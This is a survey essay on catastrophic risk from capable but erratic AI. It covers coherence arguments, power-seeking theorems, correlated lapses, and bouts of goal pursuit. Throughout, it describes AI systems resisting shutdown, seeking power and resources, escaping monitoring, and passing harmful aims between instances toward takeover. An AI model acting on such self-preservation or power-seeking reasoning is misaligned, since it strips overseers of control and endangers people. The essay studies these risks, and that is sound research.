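# Catastrophic Harm from Highly Capable but Incoherent AI Systems

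## The risk argument and what "incoherent" means

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it for decades. The best-known argument concerns a very capable system that steadily pursues a single goal that its makers did not intend. Such a system is a stable optimizer, meaning that it steers towards the same outcome across time, contexts and copies of itself.

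Most widely used AI systems today run on language models, programs that continue a piece of text, and these often fail inconsistently. The same model may answer a question well, then badly, then badly in a different way. It therefore matters whether only a stable optimizer could cause a disaster, or whether capable but erratic systems could too.

### The classical argument

The argument has many versions. Their common core runs roughly like this:

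1. People build a highly capable system, one that plans well and can predict what its actions will lead to.
2. The system has a lasting goal. (This step assumes a stable optimizer.)
3. The goal differs from what people want.
4. For most goals, power and survival make success more likely.
5. The system therefore seeks power and resists shutdown or correction.
6. If it is capable enough, it succeeds, and people lose control for good.

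The case for a mismatch of goals starts from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. The thesis concerns what is possible and gives little reason to think a mismatch is likely. To argue that it is likely, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point to reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to a score for its behaviour. The score may reward the wrong thing, as when a system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting them without winning the race. Even if the score is sound, what the system learns may carry over badly to new situations. One system that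 had learned to pick up shields as protection against monsters kept picking them up where there were no monsters.

The argument that advanced AI systems would seek power is older. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) used "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced systems will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk transcript, Omohundro (2009) illustrated them with a chess robot. A robot that values only chess will try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play while it is off. It will also try to acquire computing hardware, even hardware that belongs to someone else, because more hardware means more or better chess. Bostrom generalized the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range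 of situations. These aims include surviving and keeping the final goal unchanged. For software, Bostrom considered keeping the goal in a sense more fundamental than survival, since a program can be replaced by an exact copy that pursues the same goal.

Bostrom argues that an agent has an interest in surviving because it has a goal that extends some way into the future. An agent without such a goal gains nothing from surviving. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) state explicitly that the scenario requires systems that "remain coherent optimizers over a long horizon".

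In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on the ones before it. The premises are that, by 2070, (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build capable systems that plan and that understand what power is good for; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six hold at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

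Carlsmith wrote that the argument does not require AI systems to maximize any mathematical function, plan in all circumstances, or keep the same objectives in every setting. But his later essay on the conditions for power-seeking includes "adequate execution coherence", meaning that the system must carry out the plan it has chosen and not drop it for other priorities. He also requires an adequate time horizon. A system that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes may have no time to break into other computers, even if the extra computing power would help. The argument thus requires much less than perfect consistency, but the system must stay stable long enough to gain power and use it. Critics such as Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubt that useful AI systems will be goal-directed in a strong enough sense.

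### Why one model behaves differently from run to run

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training sets its numerical parameters, called weights. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In a process called sampling, ordinary software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Two answers to the same question can therefore differ, because once the draws produce different tokens, the model continues each answer from different text.

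Small chances add up over a long answer. Suppose at each of 200 points the model gives one continuation a probability of 99%. The chance that a run takes the most likely continuation all 200 times is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. Most departures only change the wording, but one may replace a correct reasoning step with a wrong one.

Operators can remove most of this randomness by always taking the most probable token. Behaviour will still vary with the context, which is the text available to the model as it works, including instructions, messages, files and its own earlier output. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. A company can run a great many instances at once from the same weights. They share whatever training put into those weights, including flaws, but one instance has no information about another's context unless text passes between them.

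An agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model writes a command in an agreed format, for example to open a file or run a program. Other software executes the command and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there, perhaps for hundreds of rounds. In SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks that Hägele and colleagues used, agents fix reported bugs in real software projects, and automatic tests check the fixes. A chance difference at the start matters more for an agent than in conversation, because an agent that happens to open one file first learns different things from an agent that opens another, and each then plans from what it has seen.

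To make use of this variation, Hägele and colleagues gave a fixed model the same task at least 30 times in most of their experiments, with a new random seed each time, and compared the results. In one of their examples, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 answered a question about disconnection differently on nearly every attempt. This is only an illustration, but it is relevant because under the classical argument we would expect a settled attitude to being switched off.

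A lasting goal could reside in a model's weights or arise from its context. If training has put the goal in the weights, every instance has it, which resembles Bostrom's scenario of copies that carry on one another's work. If the goal arises from something in the context, it lasts only as long as that text does, and other instances acquire it only if the text reaches them.

### Four senses of coherence

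In general, coherence is how far a system's actions fit together as the pursuit of one set of goals. Writers on AI risk use the word for at least four more specific properties:

- *Consistent preferences.* A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, and New York to Chicago, also prefers Memphis to Chicago.
- *The same errors across repeated attempts.* A model that gets the capital of Australia wrong answers "Sydney" all thirty times.
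- *Consistency within one long task.* An agent that sets out to put a firm's accounts in order is still doing so six hours later, by the same rules.
- *The ability to orchestrate many actions towards one end.* A shipyard gets several thousand people and suppliers to finish one ship.

The oldest of these notions, consistent preferences, comes from economics. If a system's preferences are consistent, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the system always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Omohundro gives the example of a traveller with inconsistent preferences, who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. No set of utilities fits these preferences, because the utility of Memphis would have to be greater than itself. The traveller drives in circles, using fuel on each leg without ending up better off. Omohundro argued that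 a system able to examine and rewrite itself would find and remove such weaknesses, and would eventually behave like the rational agent of economic theory. Arguments like this, called coherence arguments, are one reason early writers expected a stable optimizer.

Hägele and colleagues measured what they now call error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. In February 2026, a forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that this measure has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A model that almost never errs can have high error-incoherence, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. One of the study's authors replied that the word had indeed caused confusion and offered "cross-sample error-consistency"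 as a more exact name. The reply distinguished this property from a low error rate and from whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent with one another.

There are other cases in which an agent has one of the four properties but lacks another. Good play in rock-paper-scissors requires randomness, so a player with entirely consistent preferences will act differently from game to game. A participant in the forum debate made this point about optimal strategies in general. An agent may also hold firmly to one aim throughout a task, then just as firmly to a different one when the task is run again. Carlsmith's execution coherence requires consistency within one long task, but not across separate attempts by the same model.

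Another participant in the same debate drew a further distinction about orchestration, between relative and absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together at all. The participant judged Google less coherent, in the relative sense, than it was when it had fewer than ten employees, even though it is now far more capable. A large company has departments that duplicate or obstruct each other's work, so much of what they could achieve together is lost. In the absolute sense, Google is surely more coherent now, since ten people could not run a worldwide search engine, an advertising business and a fleet of data centres. The word "mess" fits a lack of relative coherence, while a lack of absolute coherence is better described as a limit on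 what the system can do.

### Catastrophe and two possible routes to it

Bales and colleagues reserve the word "catastrophic" for globally devastating harm and for threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. They regard the pedestrian deaths caused by self-driving cars as tragic but far below that scale. Carlsmith writes more narrowly about existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An intermediate definition suits the question of erratic systems: a catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, as opposed to a serious accident from which people recover. By this definition, a meltdown at a single power station is an accident, and so is a week in which payments fail across a continent, provided that order returns.

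Erratic systems might conceivably cause catastrophic harm through lapses, which are harmful mistakes or omissions that serve no goal of the system. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* quotes an example from the announcement of the study by Hägele and colleagues, in which an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. A single lapse of this kind is an accident. Catastrophe would take many at about the same time, in places that depend on each other. Instances of one model could lapse together because they share weights and often receive the same updates and similar inputs. For example, a faulty update could lead thousands of instances watching over power grids, waterworks and hospitals to misread the same alarm. The danger from such correlated lapses would depend on how many services failed before people could take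 over by hand.

The alternative is a bout of goal pursuit, a limited period in which an instance competently pursues an aim nobody gave it, then stops or changes aim. Such an instance would be inconsistent from one attempt to the next but quite consistent during the bout. It might do irreversible damage before the bout ended. The aim might also persist after the instance ended, if the instance left it in shared notes, messages or files and other instances adopted it. This is deployment-time spread, in which a harmful aim or habit passes from one instance to others after release.

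The two routes differ in how the system responds when people try to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown, which is passive however severe, with damage from agents that work against attempts to contain them. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread. Lapses are passive in the same way. A system that has merely made a mistake does not resist correction, and it can act only with the powers people have already given it. During a bout, an instance may resist correction and seek further powers.

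## Theory: does catastrophe need a stable optimizer?

Today's language models often lack the stability that the classical argument requires. Some theorists have argued that this is temporary. In their view, inconsistency puts a system at a disadvantage, so a sufficiently capable system will become consistent whether or not anyone intends it to.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent has $100 and painting C. It prefers painting A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay $1 to swap a painting for one it prefers. A dealer offers B, and the agent pays $1. The dealer then offers A, and the agent pays another dollar. The dealer then offers C, and because the agent prefers C to A, it pays a third dollar. It now has the painting it began with and $97. After 32 more rounds of the same three trades, it has C and $1.

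Each trade was an improvement by the agent's own standards, but its preferences combined to produce a loss. Economists call this a money pump. An agent that ranked A first, B second and C third would have paid $2, ended up with A and refused to trade further.

The step from here to the rational agent of economic theory uses a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. The expected utility of a lottery is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. If A is worth 10, B is worth 6 and C is worth 0, the agent should prefer B for certain (6) to an even chance of A or C (5). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit this pattern exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

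- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence.* If the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- *Continuity.* If X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

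Circular preferences violate Transitivity. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs the wider argument that writers on AI have built from such cases:

1. An agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
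2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
3. They will therefore maximize expected utility.

Writers then usually add that such maximizers gather resources and resist shutdown.

### Consistency without goals

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objected to that last addition because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. One such function, U(h, a), equals 1 if the agent would take action a after a history of the world h, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets the highest possible score by doing what it would have done anyway.

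Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximize a utility function of this kind and nobody can pump money out of them, yet neither is trying to achieve anything. Even a mistake in such a function can have trivial consequences, such as a stubbed toe if the function wrongly gives a 1 to a history in which somebody stubs one. Shah also pointed out that Omohundro's argument derives drives from goals that it assumes an AI system has, and consistency alone does not give a system goals.

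Shah agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot. People may have good reasons to build goal-directed systems, but that is a claim about people, which the mathematics of consistency cannot settle. In a 2019 reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez argued that an agent worth modelling as a utility maximizer will look goal-directed. For a twitching robot, the utility function adds nothing to a plain description of the twitching. A related reply is that a list of responses to every possible history would not fit in the physical universe, so any real system must generate its behaviour from something far more compact. This rules out arbitrary lists but not the twitching robot, which is also compact.

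The forum post *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) gives examples of useful systems with built-in limits. One is a trading program that copies a profit-maximizing program's trades when they are legal and otherwise makes no trade. It maximizes a utility function over its own actions, and it will never break the law for money. Another is a chess program that considers only legal moves, which can be far better than any human without ever trying to hack its opponent. The post concedes that such limits may weaken as systems approach superintelligence, because people will want to give them broader tasks and it may be hard to check during training whether a system is obeying a rule such as "don't fool us".

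### The pull towards consistency

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that Shah had shown only what is logically possible. Pressure towards consistency can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. An observer who invents a utility function to fit an agent's behaviour does not make the agent consistent.

Grace's example is a software assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had for $5. An observer could say that the assistant enjoys talking to the gym's sales program. If instead it wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, but weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, it is wasting $52 a year by its own standards. It then has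 a reason to fix the problem if it can notice it, and so do its makers and its owner.

The pressure toward coherence can come from the agent itself, from design and training, or from competition between agents. Grace expects an agent's goals to change little as it becomes more coherent. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to adopt an unrelated goal. It will also waste less effort, and so push harder in one direction. An incoherent agent is like a company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans and spends much of its effort undoing its own work.

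Grace did not claim to know how strong the pull toward consistency is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. An agent's attempt to fix its preferences can also fail. Grace's 2022 essay gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

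For language models, the pressure toward coherence comes mainly from training and the market, which reward consistency in what they measure. An agent that fixes software bugs will get better at staying focused on the bug, but that gives little reason to expect its instances to agree about matters that no test covers.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley disputes the first premise of the argument, that agents which don't maximize expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies. Writers on AI risk often treat this as a proven theorem, so he examines the theorems they cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result links the four axioms to a utility function and does not concern exploitation. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses on a set of bets, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem deals with dominated strategies,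 but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity.

The remaining arguments are money pumps, which have assumptions of their own. Thornley focuses on Completeness because the most careful money pumps for the other axioms assume it. Completeness rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps. For example, an agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to either one may not create a preference. If the agent were indifferent between them, as people are between two pots of ten dollars, an extra dollar on either side would decide the matter.

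A dealer can try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, trades them for the album, and then trades the album for the egg alone. It accepts each trade because it does not prefer what it is giving up, but it ends up a dollar poorer. The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it then refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. This rule never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences contain no cycles, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from them. Such an agent does not maximize expected utility, yet nobody can money-pump it. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the general claim precisely and proves it false.

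To follow Thornley's rule, an agent must remember which options it turned down, and an instance of a language model can do this only if the record is in its context. If many instances trade for one owner without sharing records, they could lose money that a single agent following the rule would keep, which gives the owner a reason to connect them.

None of this shows that advanced systems will be safe, because an agent with gaps in its preferences may still want some things very much. Adam Bales suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that a clear idea of which goals, if any, an advanced system is likely to develop sometimes matters more than a formal model of how it decides.

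### Patchy goals

How goal-directed does a system have to be before it is dangerous? Strict utility maximization takes more computation than any physical system can perform, so every real agent falls short of it. Grace's 2022 essay calls such agents pseudo-agents and places them on a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, a device that also opens and closes the windows is further along, and one that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees is much further along.

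Grace thinks many useful systems could be "weak pseudo-agents", which make an outcome more likely in familiar conditions without searching for new ways to achieve it. A household robot could consist of a huge number of if-then rules and still tidy the house reliably. Nothing in it would lead it to seek power or make itself more consistent. Other systems might forecast and plan strategically, like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but never consider manipulating everybody's brains. Buyers might well prefer such systems if stronger maximizers tend to do damage. Because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer, Grace expects the market to settle on more goal-directedness than is good for society, but she sees no reason to think the level would be very high. Nobody has measured how much goal-directedness a disaster requires.

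Other critics doubt "strong coherence", the idea that one fixed goal governs everything an advanced system does. No animal works that way. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but it gave mammals fear, play and friendship, which people value for their own sake and more in some situations than others. Like evolution, neural network training keeps whatever worked, so it may produce a similar bundle of context-dependent habits. An agent with many such values would have little reason to replace them all with one goal, since that goal would serve most of them less well.

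Defenders of the classical view answer that long tasks require coherence, whatever kind of mind does them. A system that works on a software project for three weeks has to direct thousands of actions toward that project, and AI companies are trying hard to build systems that can. An agent with jumbled values might also build a successor with a single goal.

Both sides could be right. A model's weights may hold no lasting goal, as the critics argue, but the model still has to keep one throughout a single long run, as the defenders argue. Such a model could pursue goals for limited periods.

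### From wanting power to taking it

Even a steady goal may not lead to a takeover. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes claims of very different strength behind Bostrom's thesis. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

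Some theorists have tried to close this distance with mathematics. In a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which Thorstad examines in detail, an agent moves between states and collects a reward R(s) in each state s. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count, and V*(s, γ) is the most the agent can collect starting from s. The power of a state is then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

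where E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each is. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for merely being in s, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues then shuffle the rewards among the states. If one state offers all the options of another and more, the shuffles that make it more powerful outnumber those that make the other more powerful. The only option in the shutdown state is to stay there, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

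Thorstad doubts that this tells us much about any actual agent. Suppose an agent puts a value of 3 on being shut down, 2 on each of two positions in a room to its left, and 1 on each of two positions in a room to its right. It will shut itself down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it will go right. But the agent acts on the values it has, so counting shuffles is informative only if training picks values in a way that resembles shuffling.

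He also asks what happens if we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might, for example, count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being shut down, in which case counting states is not a good guide to behaviour.

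Thorstad's other evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours for research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answer about an imaginary situation is a poor guide to how it would act with real tools in a long task.

Thorstad's bank example also implies that inconsistency makes a model more dangerous if its usual values are good. Thorstad is safe to have around because he holds his other values every day. A model might give weight to human welfare in nearly every run but pursue a task in a few runs as though human welfare did not matter.

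### A theorem about competence

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the danger lies in "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". They study objectives that score an agent only by outcomes. In their model, a designer's true preferences, r*, are too complex to write down, so the agent receives an approximation, r̂, and chooses the policy that scores best on r̂, given what it knows about the world.

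They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best expected result, judged by r*, from a policy chosen without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best expected result from an agent that knows the world well but optimizes an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. For example, a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the whole world to get the camera images that score highest. In the cases they have in mind, this is far worse than falling over. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two baselines.

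Under the paper's conditions, almost any fixed objective of this type leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. To prevent that through the objective alone, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about r*. Random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results.

That last result is less reassuring about erratic systems than it sounds, because "random" here means uninformed. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid. If it acts at random, it does little harm because it could hardly get any change accepted, let alone a destructive one. Language-model agents routinely get changes accepted. They know a great deal about software and power grids, but they use that knowledge erratically.

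The grid example also assumes that people can still run the grid themselves, so an agent that does nothing leaves the utility no worse off than before. If the operators have handed over the work and lost the skill to do it, the agent's inaction can black out a region.

The agent in the model chooses one policy for one fixed objective, so it is a stable optimizer by construction. The theorem supports the claim that, under its conditions, such an optimizer is enough for catastrophe. The theorem does not cover a knowledgeable agent whose aims change from run to run.

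### Dangerous neighbours

When Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that capable AI would be a "hot mess" and so unlikely to pursue a wrong goal relentlessly, several readers replied that a mess can be dangerous too. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Jakub) imagines giving the US Congress the power to achieve almost anything it wants. It argues that Congress, however messy, would surely seek useful means to its ends, so an agent needs to be "just somewhat coherent" to do the same. The example shows that an agent can want power without being very consistent. But Congress is given its power in this example, which leaves out the difficulty of taking power from people who resist. Congress can also sustain long projects in ways an incoherent AI might not, because it has existed for more than two centuries and has written records and staff who can resume a project after an election.

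One commenter on the forum post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* proposes replacing intelligence in the classical argument with "general competence", the product of a system's intelligence and its coherence. Doubling a system's intelligence while halving its coherence would then leave it just as dangerous. The commenter adds that training and the market select for general competence, since incoherent agents do badly in both. The proposal is plausible for short plans, but multiplying by coherence once is too simple for long ones. If each stage of a plan goes wrong 10% of the time and errors are never repaired, a plan with two stages succeeds 81% of the time and one with twenty stages about 12%. Greater capability can compensate, mostly by making plans shorter or by catching mistakes.

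In the best-known reply, workers building a dam flood the anthills in the valley. They have nothing against ants, and it would not help the ants if the workers quarrelled over the plans or changed them every month. Another commenter on the hot mess post makes the same point with amoebas. Humans are much less consistent than amoebas, yet they kill them whenever they pour bleach down a drain. A powerful agent can therefore harm a weaker one without being the more coherent of the two. Someone who finds incoherence reassuring can still argue that it makes harm less likely than the difference in power would suggest, but they have to show that incoherence grows fast enough to offset growing power. The commenter expects the opposite for the worst cases, because more powerful agents cause more destructive accidents, even if they cause fewer of them.

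The anthill argument assumes an enormous gap in capability and no effective opposition. Ants did not design the dam builders, can't read their plans and can't switch them off. People can destroy an anthill in one careless afternoon, but the damage is local. A participant in the forum thread *Help me to understand AI alignment* points out that people have not killed all the ants, or even tried. A catastrophe for humanity would take either one very large act or many harmful ones. People have driven species to extinction without meaning to, but mostly through decades of hunting, farming and building that served steady economic purposes.

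A similar reply is that people control the earth and the fate of the gorillas even though, as a commenter on Jakub's notes observes, they sabotage themselves all the time. Gaining that control took tens of thousands of years, and nobody followed a single plan throughout. Each generation continued what others had begun through language, custom, law and institutions. Short-lived AI instances could do something similar through shared files and tools, which is a form of deployment-time spread. But people would at least have a chance to understand what was happening and organize against it, which gorillas never could.

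Lauro Langosco, quoted in the same notes, would drop coherence altogether and ask how much influence a system has on its environment. In Langosco's view, too much influence will kill people if it is directed at an outcome they can't choose. A system with undirected influence is still dangerous, but it can cause a catastrophe only by destroying a great deal by accident, and it will not work around the people who try to contain it.

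Two further arguments do not require a scheming agent. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work and participation. If AI gradually replaces that work and participation, institutions could stop serving people without any system trying to seize power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden takeover with an accumulative route, in which many smaller AI-related harms weaken society until a shock causes it to collapse. The first argument works best if AI is reliable, because people hand over most to systems that do the work well. The second allows for erratic systems, whose lapses could be among the accumulating harms, but misuse and surveillance could weaken society just as well. Both processes take years, whereas correlated lapses and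 bouts of goal pursuit could cause damage in hours or days.

### The weakest conditions for catastrophe

A catastrophe through goal pursuit does not need a stable optimizer. It is enough for the following to hold together once:

1. An instance, or a group of them, pursues an aim that conflicts with human survival or control, and no other value active in that run holds it back.
2. It has enough capability and access, or can get them, to do harm on a catastrophic scale.
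3. The aim lasts until the harm can no longer be undone.
4. People, and the systems they use for defence, fail to stop it before then.

Let L be how long the aim lasts, and T the time needed to do irreversible harm despite any resistance. The last two conditions then amount to L > T. A stable optimizer has no limit on L, so it can wait years for a good opportunity. An erratic system whose bouts last six hours can do such harm only if T is below six hours, unless something outside the instance prolongs the aim, such as notes that other instances read or a successor built to pursue it. T falls as systems become more capable and people give them more access, and rises as defences improve. With many instances running, a bout that meets the conditions can be very rare in any one of them and still happen somewhere.

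Whether a short bout of harmful behavior could cause a catastrophe also depends on the kind of harm. An engineered disease would keep spreading after the AI instance that released it had moved on to something else, so a short bout might cause mass death. Lasting loss of human control is harder to cause this way, because someone or something has to keep control after the bout ends.

Lapses can add up to a catastrophe only if they take down services people need to survive, and for longer than people can cope without them. Arithmetic can partly show whether enough lapses would coincide.

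## Lapses that coincide: the arithmetic and the measured overlap between models

Suppose a million AI agents together average one lapse a day. (The numbers in this example and the next are made up for illustration.) People can easily cope with one lapse a day. But the average doesn't show whether the lapses happen one at a time or all at once, and a catastrophe would require a great many at once.

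### One average, two worst days

If a million agents lapse independently, each with a one-in-a-million chance on a given day, the chance of exactly k lapses that day is very close to e⁻¹/k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. About 37% of days have no lapse and another 37% have one. A day with ten or more comes about once in 25,000 years. A thousand lapses in one day is practically impossible, with a probability below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰.

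Now suppose that lapses come only from a shared trigger, such as a faulty update that reaches every agent. Each day the trigger has a 2 in a million chance of occurring, and when it occurs, half the agents lapse. The average is still one lapse a day (500,000 × 0.000002). Nearly every year has no lapses, but in any given year there is about a 0.07% chance (365 × 0.000002) that half a million agents lapse at once.

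If a trigger has a daily probability q and makes a fraction f of N agents lapse, the average is N × q × f lapses a day, but a day when the trigger occurs has N × f. A common trigger that affects few agents can have the same average as a rare one that affects most of them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar point about expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The total expected loss across an economy is the same whether or not losses in its different parts tend to happen together, so it doesn't show how likely several severe losses are to coincide.

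A long record of lapses may not help either. Suppose nine-tenths of the lapses are independent and the rest come from a shared trigger with a chance of 2 in 10 million per day. Operators would see about nine lapses every ten days, scattered at random, and ten years of records would have a better than 99.9% chance of containing no trace of the trigger. To find it, they would have to test for shared causes directly, for example by giving many agents the same bad input.

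Four safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in ten will together miss one in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same actions. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about defence in depth, the strategy of stacking several imperfect protections, which depends for its success on how correlated the protections' failures are. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a measurement by McDonnell and colleagues of a system of three automated classifiers, which erred together 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Those classifiers were older kinds of machine-learning program, so the number does not carry over to language models.

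### How long a bout lasts

A bout of goal pursuit is dangerous only if it lasts long enough to do irreversible harm. Suppose a bout has a 10% chance of ending in each hour. The average bout then lasts ten hours, and about half end within seven. The chance that a bout lasts 100 hours is 0.9^100, or about 27 in a million.

How often a 27-in-a-million bout occurs depends on how many bouts begin. If agents carry out 100 million runs a day and one run in 10,000 includes a bout, 10,000 bouts begin each day, and one that will last 100 hours begins about every four days.

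The calculation assumes that nobody detects the bouts. If monitoring also has a 5% chance of catching a bout in each hour, the share that lasts 100 hours falls from 27 in a million to about one in six million. Even a small, steady chance of detection therefore makes long bouts much rarer. The effect is weaker if some bouts are much harder to notice than others, because those will survive.

The calculation also assumes that all bouts are equally competent and equally likely to end. If one bout in a thousand instead had only a 1% chance of ending each hour, the average length would rise only from 10 hours to 10.1, but nearly 400 in a million bouts would last at least 100 hours. Competence could vary too. A bout might last for days without achieving anything because the instance is confused, or a short one might succeed because the instance already has the access it needs.

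Finally, it assumes that the instance gets no help from others, so it leaves out deployment-time spread.

### Failures from which people cannot recover

A catastrophe would require many systems to fail together in a way that people cannot fix in time. *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes how this might happen.

Machine learning tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. Some of these may be influence-seeking, tending to expand the system's own power. They would also do well in training, since a high score is a good way to gain influence. At first, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money. People respond to these failures, perhaps so effectively that they never see a medium-sized accident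 that would alert them to the risk of a larger one.

In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure". A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures worsen the shock, which exposes more systems to conditions unlike those in their training, and these fail too. Frightened people make further mistakes. The influence-seeking systems now stop behaving as intended, because they have more to gain from controlling what comes after the disaster than from cooperating with existing institutions.

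Much of this could be reversible, since engineers can restart a power station and reinstall software. But the scenario requires people to depend so heavily on the systems that they cannot do without them during the crisis. If they can run the grid and distribute food by hand within a week or two, the cascade is only a serious accident. The scenario also requires an obstacle to rebuilding afterwards. For Christiano this is the influence-seeking systems that remain, which people probably could not get rid of. He sees this as the key difference from an ordinary accident or conflict.

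In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people could not take back work they had delegated to an enormous AI workforce. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them. The first reason applies to erratic systems as much as to stable optimizers, because a country where no one remembers how to run the waterworks depends on whatever runs them now. The second requires systems that keep resisting for as long as people try to take the work back.

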